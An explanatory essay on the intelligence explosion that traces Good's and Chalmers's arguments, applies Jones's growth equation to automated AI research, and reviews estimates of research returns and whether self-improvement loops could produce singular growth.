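# The Intelligence Explosion as the End Point of AI Progress, and Why Its Date Is Disputed

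## What is an intelligence explosion, and what does the question about it ask?

An intelligence explosion is a runaway acceleration in artificial intelligence (AI) progress, driven by AI systems that improve AI. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define it by its pace, with advances that would otherwise take years arriving in months or less. The idea dates from the 1960s, and for decades few academics paid it much attention. It has become a practical matter because AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, and the leading companies aim to automate the rest of their research and development (R&D). Well-informed people disagree sharply about whether that would set off an explosion, and when.

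### Good's argument and its missing premise

Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for the BBC radio programme The '51 Society, said that once machines began to think, they would probably soon outstrip human powers. The statistician I. J. Good proposed the mechanism. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined engineers who build a machine with the latent intelligence of a gifted baby, educate it, teach it about its own construction and ask it to design a larger and more economical successor. The result would be an "explosive" development in science, far faster than any before it.

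The version that people usually quote came three years later. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. The reasoning from there is short:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every human being at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
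3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any human being could.
4. Those machines could design better ones in turn, and so on.
5. So there would be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good added that such a machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

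The first three steps are hard to fault. If people built the machine, and the machine is a better designer than people are, then it should be able to design something better than itself. The argument is weaker at "and so on", which assumes that the design step can repeat. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good left this assumption implicit. Repetition is also not enough for an explosion, because the definition of an ultraintelligent machine doesn't specify how large each improvement will be.

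In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) calls the missing premise the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its designer, intelligence grows more than a hundredfold after 49 generations. In Chalmers's example of the thesis failing, a 10 percent gain leads to only a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Every machine still designs a better one, as Good said it would, but intelligence never rises more than about 21 percent above its starting point. Good's stated premises hold in both cases, so they do not imply an explosion on their own.

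The thesis might fail because of diminishing returns, as in that example, or because intelligence has a ceiling, a possibility Good admitted in 1962 but thought unlikely. It might also fail because more intelligent systems may not be better designers. Chalmers replies that the thesis only has to hold for one type of system, over enough steps to get far beyond human ability. That seems right, but it means that logic alone can't settle the question. We would have to measure how much each improvement adds to a system's design ability, and over what range. Economists now express this question as a growth equation.

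Chalmers shows that the argument for an intelligence explosion works even if intelligence is not a single thing that machines can have more of. It needs only a capacity that amplifies itself, meaning that a system with more of it is proportionately better at making systems that have it. Programming ability is one candidate. Other abilities would then increase only to the extent that they correlate with the self-amplifying one, and Chalmers thinks scientific ability is more likely to do so than a talent for happiness. So an explosion in AI research skill would not automatically be an explosion in every other ability.

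Another name for the intelligence explosion is "the singularity", a term that comes from the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who first used it in print in 1983. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) applied it to the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, after which the models people use to think about the future would no longer work. The physicist and mathematician John von Neumann had earlier spoken of an approaching "singularity" in human affairs, though Vinge thought he meant ordinary technical progress. The word now covers almost any rapid and unpredictable technological change, which makes it poorly suited to careful argument. In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a quantity goes to infinity, and some of the growth models contain one.

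### The feedback loop today

Good pictured one machine designing the next, while current accounts describe a workforce doing the design. Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce as they get better and faster at AI research, and this workforce builds still better AI systems, which enlarge the workforce again.

The workforce can grow so quickly because software is easy to copy. A company that has trained one system able to do a top researcher's job can run as many copies as its computers will hold. Tom Davidson, who studies the scenario at the non-profit Forethought Research, thinks the number of people behind today's biggest AI innovations may be only in the double digits. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* compares a switch to millions of automated researchers to going from a single family doing all AI research to a city the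 size of New York doing it. Chan and colleagues estimate that the computers available to one leading developer could already run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands. Their estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost about as much to run as today's systems, though the first ones might not.

In the other half of the loop, a new system can be better in two ways. It may be more capable, so that it picks better experiments or finds ideas that its predecessor would have missed. Or it may do the same work with less computing power, so that the same machines can run more copies of it. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI does all of the research, efficiency gains alone, even at their present pace, would multiply the automated workforce a hundredfold over months or years. The number of researchers in the United States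 took seven decades to grow by that much.

Feedback of this sort is not new. Better computer chips run better chip-design software, which helps engineers design better chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that most technologies arguably show some feedback of this kind, and that AI has done so for a long time. AI may differ in how much of the work passes to the machines. Better design software does not add engineers or make them much cleverer, so progress is still limited by what they can do. An AI system that takes over their tasks removes that limit, and each further advance then speeds up a larger part of the process.

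The loop can run through hardware or software. Hardware here means compute, the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI systems and to test research ideas. Software means algorithms, training data, code and the way a laboratory organises its research. The two routes differ mainly in how long one trip round the loop takes, which Ord calls the generation time.

Some early versions of the argument relied on faster hardware. Chalmers quotes a 1996 essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, which observes that computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work. Once AI systems are the designers, the first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and an unlimited number of doublings fits inside four years. The sum is correct, but it leaves out the years needed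 to manufacture each new generation of chips and install them in a data centre, however fast the designers think.

Software avoids most of that delay. A better algorithm can run on existing machines almost as soon as someone finds it, and an improved AI system can be used in the research that produced it. A long training run can still take three months or more, but a loop that takes months can repeat many times while a chip factory is being built. For this reason, and because AI systems are improving quickly at this kind of work, Chan and colleagues focus on a software-driven intelligence explosion, which comes from software advances alone while compute stays roughly constant.

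### The process, the outcome and the milestones

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which help to build the next. Ord uses the term whether people still do almost all of the work or AI does all of it, and whether capabilities explode, progress merely runs some multiple faster, or the gains fizzle out. *When AI builds itself*, published in 2026 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reserves the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. Recursive self-improvement is already happening in Ord's sense but has not begun in Anthropic's, and the company calls it "not inevitable". Much of the apparent disagreement about whether AI is "improving itself" comes from this difference in usage.

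Fully automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion but does not guarantee one. Cunningham and colleagues criticise treating the two as equivalent. In their models, a laboratory with no human researchers can still slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the AI systems' ability to find them. They also distinguish being able to automate research from actually doing so, because regulation or slow adoption could keep people in jobs that AI could do equally well.

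Human-level AI and superintelligence are levels of ability, whereas an explosion is a rate of change. Human-level AI, in Chalmers's usage, is at least as intelligent as an average person. Superintelligence is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks; Chalmers suggests a gap as wide as the one between the most intelligent human and a mouse. AI could reach either level without an explosion. For instance, if engineers produced human-level AI by copying a brain in software, copying it more accurately would not make it more intelligent, and further progress would need another method. Superintelligence might come after several decades of steady work. In principle, the loop could also start below human level, in a system that was mediocre at most things but good at improving AI.

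"Human-level" is too vague for forecasting, so forecasters have defined narrower milestones. *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses several. An Automated Coder can do all the coding at a leading AI company, and the company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. With a Superhuman AI Researcher, the company would choose automated researchers alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, not just AI research, and superintelligence lies beyond that. The research milestones can come first, so a system might run an AI laboratory before it could match a good surgeon or diplomat.

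### In what sense it is an "end point"

Calling an intelligence explosion the end point of AI progress treats it as a limiting case, the most extreme path that a self-reinforcing process could take, though the process might also stop much earlier. The idea comes from mathematical growth models, some of which have AI capability reaching infinity at a finite date. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for this outcome. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects it to happen in reality. The usual view is that the model will stop fitting at some point before that date, much as an animal population can grow exponentially for a while and then level off from overcrowding. The model may still describe the early period well, and AI ability could increase enormously during that time.

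The looser definition, years of advances in months or less, does not require progress to approach infinity. It is the better definition for most practical purposes, because knowing that progress would later level off would be little help to a government facing ten years of AI progress in six months.

Anthropic describes two less extreme futures. Progress might stall while people find uses for the AI they already have. Or AI might do most of the development work while people still choose research directions and judge results, so that gains compound but development is never fully automated. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely and that its evidence points to the second future. Much of that evidence comes from inside the company, which can see things that outsiders cannot but also has a stake in the answer. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that brought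 together AI company researchers, academics, forecasters and policy experts. They reached no consensus on whether AI progress is more likely to accelerate or plateau.

### Four questions in one

"Will there be an intelligence explosion, and when?" contains at least four questions: whether an explosion can happen, when it would start, how fast and how far it would go, and what people need to do beforehand. Disputes go wrong when people are answering different ones.

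Whether an intelligence explosion can happen depends on the premise that Good left out, and on whether something other than research talent, such as a shortage of compute, would limit the loop. The answer doesn't determine when an explosion would happen. Someone may expect AI to automate AI research within two years but deny that an explosion would follow, because they expect the gains to shrink with each generation. It is also possible to find the argument for an explosion convincing and believe that the necessary AI is decades away.

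Timelines forecast the date at which AI will reach a stated milestone, and they address when an intelligence explosion would start. Takeoff is the period between AI that can do AI research and AI far beyond human ability, and forecasts of it address how fast and how far the explosion would go. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, predicts only the time to an Automated Coder or a Superhuman AI Researcher. Its model does not treat research taste, the knack of choosing good experiments, as a separate skill, and superhuman taste might make progress after those milestones much faster. The AI Futures Project's model covers both timelines and takeoff. Its takeoff simulations range from a takeoff of a few months to an explosion that fizzles out until more compute becomes available.

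A later start can leave less time to respond if takeoff is faster. If AI takes over AI research in 2030 and then needs ten years to become superintelligent, the world has until 2040 to respond and can watch the change as it happens. If AI takes over AI research in 2035 and becomes superintelligent six months later, the world has less time overall, and only six months of it after the warning. A timeline without a takeoff speed is therefore little help in estimating how long anyone has to act.

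People can decide how to prepare for an explosion without first agreeing on the other questions. Chan and colleagues argue that progress during an explosion would be too fast for normal policymaking, so governments would have to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence came in. Participants at the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe differed widely on how likely an explosion is, but they broadly agreed that it is possible and that this is reason enough to start preparing now.

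## When does self-improvement speed up instead of fading out?

Good's argument left open how much each improvement adds to the ability to make the next one. Economists have studied a similar question about research in general and found that improvements usually become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. At first sight, this makes a speed-up look less likely.

### Ideas get harder to find

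Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared research effort with results across a range of industries, products and firms. Effort had risen substantially, while results per researcher had fallen sharply. Their main example is Moore's Law, the doubling of computer chip density every two years. By the time of the study, keeping to that schedule took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chips improved at a steady exponential rate only because the industry kept adding researchers.

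This doesn't rule out an explosion, which depends on how fast the difficulty grows compared with the gains. Over about four decades, chip density doubled some twenty times while the number of researchers doubled a little over four times, or nearly five doublings of density for each doubling of the workforce. If chips could do chip research, and doubling their density also doubled the number of researchers, the workforce would have grown much faster than steady progress required, and progress would have accelerated. The ratio would be lower for labour alone, since Chan and colleagues note that Bloom and colleagues measure research by spending, which covers equipment as well as people.

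In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use a toy model to find when self-improvement speeds up. One AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, AI systems run twice as efficiently, so the same computers can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half, and later doublings come faster still. If it takes six papers, they need three months, and the doubling after that (18 papers, four researchers) takes four and a half. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last and slows down if it takes more.

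### The growth equation

The standard way to write this down comes from the economist Charles Jones, who introduced it in 1995 to describe growth in whole economies:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

For AI, A is software quality. Researchers usually measure it by efficiency, so if A doubles, a developer can reach the same performance with half the compute. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the rate at which A increases. E is effective research labour, the number of researchers adjusted for how much they get done.

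The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers help when they work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is below 1, doubling them speeds up progress by less than that, because some of them duplicate work or get in each other's way. Economists call this the stepping-on-toes effect.

The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find (the fishing-out effect). If β is 0, a team of fixed size improves the software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the team adds the same amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage of a growing total. If β is above 1, the amount added also shrinks every year.

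Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, which equals E^λ / A^β. For this rate to hold steady, the top of the fraction has to grow as fast as the bottom, so each doubling of A requires β/λ doublings of research labour. Equivalently, software quality doubles λ/β times for each doubling of labour. Chan and colleagues call this ratio the returns to research effort, r. In the chip example it was nearly 5.

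Economists call this kind of growth semi-endogenous. Research drives progress within the model, but a fixed number of researchers would make smaller and smaller percentage gains each year. Steady progress therefore requires a growing number of researchers, and as long as researchers are human, better software does not produce more of them.

### What full automation changes

Now suppose that AI systems do all of the research. If A measures how efficiently those systems run, then doubling A lets the same computers run twice as many of them. Research labour is then proportional to software quality, or E = kA, where k is a constant. Putting this into the equation gives

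dA/dt = A^(1−β) × (kA)^λ = c × A^(1+λ−β), where c = k^λ

and dividing by A gives a growth rate of c × A^(λ−β).

Self-improvement speeds up if λ is larger than β. In that case r is above 1, and the growth rate rises as the software improves, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. If λ is smaller than β, r is below 1, and the software keeps improving but each doubling takes longer. If the two are equal, growth stays exponential.

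Good's argument is missing this premise, which is stated here in a form researchers can try to measure. The derivation also assumes that a shortage of compute or data does not hold the research back, and that no task still requires people.

In Jones's equation, the same values of λ and β that make progress slow down with a fixed human workforce can make it accelerate once the software does the research that improves it. The equation does not require AI to have any special property, so researchers can try to estimate r from the record of human research before full automation happens.

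### Estimates of r

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, did this for three subfields of AI: computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which systems learn by trial and error) and language models. They measured the growth of research labour in each field by counting the papers listed each year in OpenAlex, a database of academic publications. Counting papers instead of people gives more weight to researchers who publish more. They took the rate of software improvement from existing estimates for each field. Software quality has tripled, for example, if the methods of 2025 need a third of the compute that the methods of 2024 needed for the same performance.

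Their central estimates of r for the three fields range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. All three are above the threshold, but the 90 percent credible intervals are wide. Such an interval has a 90 percent chance of containing the true value if the model and data are sound. It runs from 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. For the other two fields the intervals are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so a fade-out remains possible in both. The intervals don't account for the chance that Jones's equation is wrong or that paper counts are a poor measure of research.

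### A worked example

Chan and colleagues calculate how quickly progress would accelerate at these values. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's central estimates across the three fields gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β) = 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the one before.

For the first doubling they use 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone currently take to double the efficiency of training. The second doubling then takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6, and the ninth about two weeks. The growth rate reaches ten times its starting value after between eight and nine doublings. Nine of them take

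4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, the software would be 512 times as efficient, and a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

If the doublings continue forever, the exponent in 0.76^9 grows without limit, the term shrinks to zero, and the total time is 4.5 / 0.24, or about 19 months. The model therefore fits infinitely many doublings into the two months or so after the ninth, and software quality becomes infinite. This is singular growth, so the equation must stop describing AI progress before month 19. The example is useful for the early doublings, but it can't show how far the process would go.

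Self-improvement slows down instead of speeding up if ideas get harder to find somewhat faster. Raising β alone to 1.79 lowers r to 0.78, which is inside two of Ho and Whitfill's three intervals. Each doubling then takes 31 percent longer than the last. The table gives the months from full automation until the software has improved by a given factor, with λ at 1.40 throughout.

| Improvement in software | r = 1.39 | r = 1 | r = 0.78 |
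|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 8 times | 11 | 13.5 | 18 |
| 64 times | 15 | 27 | 59 |
| 512 times | 17 | 40.5 | 151 |

The three cases are hard to tell apart at first. The first doubling takes the same time in all three, and an eightfold improvement takes between 11 and 18 months. But a 512-fold improvement takes 17 months in the accelerating case and more than twelve years in the fading one.

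If r is below 1, rapid progress eventually fades out, but AI systems could become far more capable first. The worked example starts at today's pace, which assumes that switching to automated researchers brings no immediate gain. Eth and Davidson expect the switch to cut the doubling time, perhaps from six months to one or two. If the first doubling takes one month and r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the software improves about thirtyfold in under a year. They think this is roughly comparable to the current annual improvement in leading AI systems, which comes from both better software and more and better hardware.

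### Problems with the estimates

The λ of 1.40 is hard to believe. It means that twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, as if they never duplicated each other's work and also made each other more productive. Growth economists normally assume that λ is at most 1, as Ord does in setting out the model. Ho and Whitfill call exponents above 1 unrealistic and attribute the problem to the data, which give only an average rate of software progress for each field, not a year-by-year series. When software quality and research labour both grow steadily, their growth rates can be used to estimate the ratio of λ to β, but not the two numbers separately. Ho and Whitfill hope that the ratio is still about right.

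If it is, progress still accelerates, but on a different timetable, because the pace depends on the difference between λ and β as well as their ratio. With r still at 1.39 but λ lowered to 1, β falls to 0.72. Each doubling then takes 82 percent as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up arrives after about 23 months instead of 17. The delay is not large, but the 17-month figure should be treated as an illustration, since the data behind it are barely precise enough to distinguish it from 23.

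The equation is less reliable if the workforce grows suddenly, as it would if millions of automated researchers replaced thousands of people. Jones built the model for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year. At a λ of 1.40, a thousandfold increase in labour would make progress almost 16,000 times as fast overnight, and even at a λ of 1 it would be a thousand times as fast. Ho and Whitfill object that no number of brilliant researchers could deliver unlimited progress in five minutes, because experiments take time and some discoveries have to come after others. The economist Philip Trammell has proposed a version in which the current quality of the software limits what extra researchers can achieve at once, but it is harder to fit to data.

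Growth in compute also distorts the estimates. During the years that Ho and Whitfill studied, AI developers used far more compute each year as well as more researchers. A method that counts only papers can credit researchers with progress that depended on the additional chips. Some of the best software ideas also work much better at large scale. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which brings relatively small gains when developers train without a lot of compute. If compute stopped growing, ideas like this would be worth less, and r would be lower than the historical record suggests.

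Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which better algorithms help only until there is too little compute to use them. If compute stays fixed, capabilities then stop improving, however many automated researchers are at work. But Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that the past is a good guide here. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large scale because growing compute made those the ones worth finding. Researchers with a fixed supply of chips would have a strong incentive to look for different ones, as university laboratories already do to some extent. This account of incentives seems plausible to me, but it doesn't show that enough such algorithms exist.

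Ho and Whitfill tried a second method that counts compute as a research input. They applied it to OpenAI between 2022 and 2025, using the company's staff numbers and compute spending. In continuous annual rates, compute grew at about 1.3, staff at 0.85, and the efficiency of language-model software at about 1.1. Compute took roughly two-thirds of the research budget, so the weighted average growth rate of the inputs is about 1.15. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues get an r of about 1 from a similar calculation, in which software efficiency and research inputs both triple every year.

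Those values apply when labour and compute grow together, but in a software-driven explosion only labour grows. If labour can partly make up for missing compute, as a common economic formula assumes, Ho and Whitfill calculate that r should be cut to a third of its value, which would put all of their central estimates below 1. Whether compute matters that much is a separate dispute, but an r of 1.2 to 1.9 depends on the answer.

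The counts of researchers also leave out relevant work. A count of language papers misses the computer vision research that inspired residual connections, which language models commonly use. Adding every computer vision paper would not fix this, since most have nothing to do with language models. The OpenAI figures leave out the academic research that the company draws on. These omissions matter when the missing research grew at a different rate from the research in the count. Ho and Whitfill think academic research inputs probably grew more slowly than those of the companies. Including them would lower the measured growth in effort, and so raise r.

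Another difficulty is the step E = kA. It holds exactly when A measures the efficiency of running AI systems, because doubling that efficiency doubles the number of automated researchers. But the estimates of r mostly use training efficiency. Improving that lets a developer build a more capable system with the same compute, and nobody knows how many extra researchers such a system is worth.

Ho and Whitfill let the workforce grow in proportion to A^c, where c is a constant. The growth rate then depends on A^(cλ−β), and progress accelerates if r is above 1/c. If doubling training efficiency makes the automated workforce only one and a half times as effective, r has to exceed about 1.7, near the top of the range of central estimates. If the same doubling makes the workforce three times as effective, an r of 0.65 is enough. Cunningham and colleagues consider the effect of AI capabilities on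 research effort the hardest part of the condition to measure, and they have almost no evidence for its size.

### The case for a value above 1

Eth and Davidson argue that software has probably been improving fast enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of research. According to the research group Epoch AI, the training efficiency of language models doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. An informal analysis found that the cost of running a model of given performance had halved about every 3.6 months since late 2021, though cheaper hardware and lower profit margins account for some of that. Eth and Davidson settle on a doubling time of about six months for efficiency in both training and running models.

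They then compare software progress with research effort, using Epoch AI's estimates of r for five kinds of software. The central value is 1.4 for computer vision (range 0.8 to 2.4), 1.6 for reinforcement learning, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best solution under constraints), 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic puzzle, and 0.8 for computer chess. Four of the five are above 1. Their agreement with Ho and Whitfill's paper-count estimates adds little support, because the two sets of estimates use the same approach, overlap in two fields, and share many of the same weaknesses.

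The better argument for a high r is that these estimates leave out much of what makes AI systems useful. They mostly measure gains in the main phase of training, but developers also improve systems afterwards by fine-tuning them, prompting them better or giving them tools. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which single techniques of this kind often matched a fivefold increase in training compute in particular domains. They also think AI has become economically important mainly by gaining new abilities, and less by doing old things with less compute.

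New abilities could matter even more in research. Chan and colleagues suggest that even a huge number of mediocre researchers might be unable to replace one genius. If so, making AI researchers cleverer would add more to effective labour than making them more numerous, and the simple model would understate the feedback. Ord says that when A measures efficiency, the equation describes an "efficiency explosion" in which labour becomes abundant but not more intelligent. He regards this as something of a lower bound, since automated researchers could also work on intelligence whenever that was the better use of their time. But Ho and Whitfill warn that counting intelligence could also lower r, because intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency.

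Eth and Davidson treat the historical values as provisional. Allowing for fixed hardware lowered their best guess for r from between 1 and 4 to between 0.5 and 2, partly because each increase in compute has given researchers new easy discoveries to make at the larger scale, and this would end if compute stopped growing. They still think an explosion is at least "decently likely" if AI takes over all of the research and people do not intervene. That is a reasonable view given a range that extends well to both sides of 1, but a reader who gives more weight to the OpenAI calculation could reasonably expect a fade-out.

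More analysis of the same historical data is unlikely to settle the matter. Ho and Whitfill propose experiments instead. One would give researchers randomly assigned compute budgets and compare how many software improvements they find. Another would test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. The largest tests would need as much compute as a leading company uses to train a new model, so few organisations could run them.

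Even a precise measurement would give only the current value of r. Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1, because computation has physical limits, and that nobody knows how much improvement is possible before then.

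## Where would the process end?

At the returns that Chan and colleagues used, the growth equation gives infinitely good software in month 19. Some assumption behind the equation must fail before then, and a real intelligence explosion would slow or stop at that point.

### How an equation reaches infinity

Once AI does all of the research, the equation has the form

dA/dt = kA^p, with p = 1 + λ − β

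where k is a constant. (Ord calls this exponent r, but it is a different number from the ratio λ/β.) Growth is exponential if p is 1. If p is above 1, which is the condition for self-improvement to speed up, the curve is a hyperbola. It gets steeper and steeper until it is vertical at a finite date.

A reaches infinity at a finite date even if the exponent is only slightly above 1. The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, calculated the date with k and the starting value of A both set to 1, so that one unit of time is how long A would take to grow about 2.7-fold if it kept growing at its starting percentage rate. A reaches infinity after 1 unit with an exponent of 2, after 10 units with an exponent of 1.1, and after 100 units with an exponent of 1.01. With an exponent of 1, it keeps growing but never reaches infinity.

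The date of one such forecast has just passed. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) calculated that the human population would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. Time magazine reported that year that von Foerster did not really believe this. The paper's hyperbolic curve fitted the historical data well, but *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) notes that population stopped following it around 1970. Kapitza's later version of the model never reaches infinity because it accounts for limits on how fast people can reproduce.

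Economists often avoid equations that predict infinite knowledge in finite time, because they consider that result impossible. Sandberg thinks this is too strict, because theories of gravity also contain infinities, which only show where each theory stops applying.

The AI version of the calculation goes back to Ray Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). At the time, the cost of computing halved about every four years through the work of at most several thousand creative scientists and engineers. Solomonoff assumed that the pace was proportional to their number and asked what would happen if equally capable machines joined them. Cheaper computing would buy more machine researchers, who would make computing cheaper still. If a year's budget could buy, at starting prices, as many machine researchers as there were human ones, the equations reached infinity after four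 to five years. With a tenth of that budget, they took about 11 years, and with a hundredth, about 21. The budget has so little effect because the feedback supplies most of the later growth.

Ord simplifies the example so that AI does all the work, which gives the same sum as Yudkowsky's 1996 essay. The doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, so the series ends at year 4. Solomonoff expected the equations to break down before the date at which they reach infinity, because they assumed that costs would keep falling exponentially. Up to the time he wrote, that exponential fall had required a series of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits.

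### Faster than exponential without a final date

In the equation with A^p, growth is either at most exponential or singular, meaning that it reaches infinity at a finite date. The lack of anything in between is a peculiarity of the formula. Growth is super-exponential if it eventually overtakes every exponential, and it can do so without ever becoming infinite.

Ord determines whether A reaches infinity at a finite date by adding up the time that growth takes. If A grows at speed f(A), each small increase takes a time equal to its size divided by f(A). The sum of these times from the starting level to infinity is either finite, in which case it gives the time until the singularity, or infinite, in which case there is no singularity date. The sum is finite when f(A) = A² but infinite when f(A) = A log A, even though growth in the second case is still super-exponential. A is then a double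 exponential, meaning that its exponent itself grows exponentially.

Moravec had found the same borderline. His earlier note, *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), assumed that each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies the speed of its computers, and that computers in turn produce the knowledge. These assumptions led to a singularity. Moravec thought the first was "surely too optimistic", but a singularity still occurred under a weaker assumption, in which computing power grew only as the square of knowledge. In the 2003 equations, adding a logarithm to ordinary exponential growth gave a double exponential, and squaring the logarithm produced a singularity again.

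The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who popularised the word "singularity", preferred a model in which knowledge does not become infinite at a finite date. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, he finds it hard to imagine infinite knowledge coming from finite matter and energy, and argues that the historical trends fit a double exponential. The logarithm in his model represents a network effect: when a network doubles in size, each user gains a little, but not twice as much. Kurzweil also derives a double exponential by assuming that the resources devoted to computing grow exponentially, independently of knowledge. Sandberg objects that it is unclear why those resources would not grow faster as knowledge grew, in which case the model would again reach infinity at a finite date.

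On these equations alone, super-exponential growth without a singularity looks unusual. Ord admits that only a narrow range of formulas produces it, and that even a mild tendency for ideas to get harder to find could push growth out of that range. This kind of growth looks less unusual when the model includes the time each improvement takes.

### Why the length of the loop decides it

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, with every gain feeding back at once. In practice, someone has to find an improvement, build it into a system and put the system to work before that system can help find the next one. Ord compares this to a microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker. The feedback gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound has to cross the room each time. Such short steps hardly matter, but each step in AI development can take months or years.

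Suppose A starts at 1, each trip round the loop adds A², and a trip takes six months. A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million, and after three years it is over 10 trillion. The continuous equation with the same numbers reaches infinity after only six months. The stepwise version never does, because only finitely many trips fit in before any given date and each adds a finite amount. This is true however large the gains are, and even if the trips get shorter, as long as they never get shorter than some minimum.

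So the generation time has to approach zero fast enough to keep the total time finite. If the trips take 1 year, then half a year, a quarter and so on, infinitely many of them fit into two years. If they take 1 year, then half a year, a third, a quarter and so on, their lengths also approach zero, but the total grows without limit. It takes 31 trips to get past year 4 and 12,367 to get past year 10.

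Under Ord's theorem, growth is singular if and only if the loop times add up to a finite number and the gains add up without bound. Exceeding one condition by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other.

| Loop times, in years | Gain on each trip | Infinite at a finite date? |
|---|---|---|
| Never below a fixed minimum | Any size | No |
| 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 … | A multiplied by 2^A | No |
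| 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 … | The same amount each time | Yes |
| 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 … | 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 … | No |

Solomonoff's example passes the test because faster computers shorten each trip around the loop. The 19-month example is harder to defend. It includes doubling times but no loop time, and by the third doubling, the doubling time is already shorter than a three-month training run. That could still happen if one run brought several doublings, or if developers found improvements that didn't need a new run. But to reach infinity in month 19, the loop itself would have to shrink to days, then seconds, then less. Doubling times that shrink towards zero show only that growth is super-exponential.

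Other models give the same result. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) adds a fixed delay to Jones's equation. Research labour then depends on how good the software was one delay ago, while the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on how good it is now. This removes the singularity for every value of r, but growth is still extreme if r is above 1, because in the long run the total improvement is raised to the power r over each delay. At an r of 1.39, software a thousand times better than at the start would be roughly 15,000 times better one delay later, and more than 600,000 times better after another.

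*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) examines how a small extra improvement grows with each cycle of self-improvement. Doing more research per month speeds up this growth only to a point. If each cycle takes six months and doubles the extra improvement, it can't double faster than every six months, however much research is done in that time.

The time an improvement loop takes depends on what is being improved. Replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips might take decades, and designing a better training run takes months. An AI system can rewrite its own scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds. But the shortest loops improve only a small part of the system, and a model that keeps rewriting its scaffold will probably run out of useful changes unless the model gets better too. Ord expects every loop to have some minimum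 time, which seems right for anything that involves training or experiments. He wants AI companies to report how long their improvement loops take.

### What A measures

The discussion so far treats A as a number, but there is no agreed way to put a number on intelligence. Most AI research measures a range of abilities by the share of test tasks that a system completes. The AI researcher François Chollet argues that intelligence is efficiency at learning new abilities, so a system that learns the same thing from less data or compute is more intelligent. Researchers who agreed on this definition would still have to decide how much each ability counts.

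Much recent progress in AI has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check. Ord thinks performance might level off where there is no clear way to rate an answer, even with unlimited computing power. Growth models measure efficiency, which could then go to infinity in the model while AI systems remained worse than people at some kinds of work.

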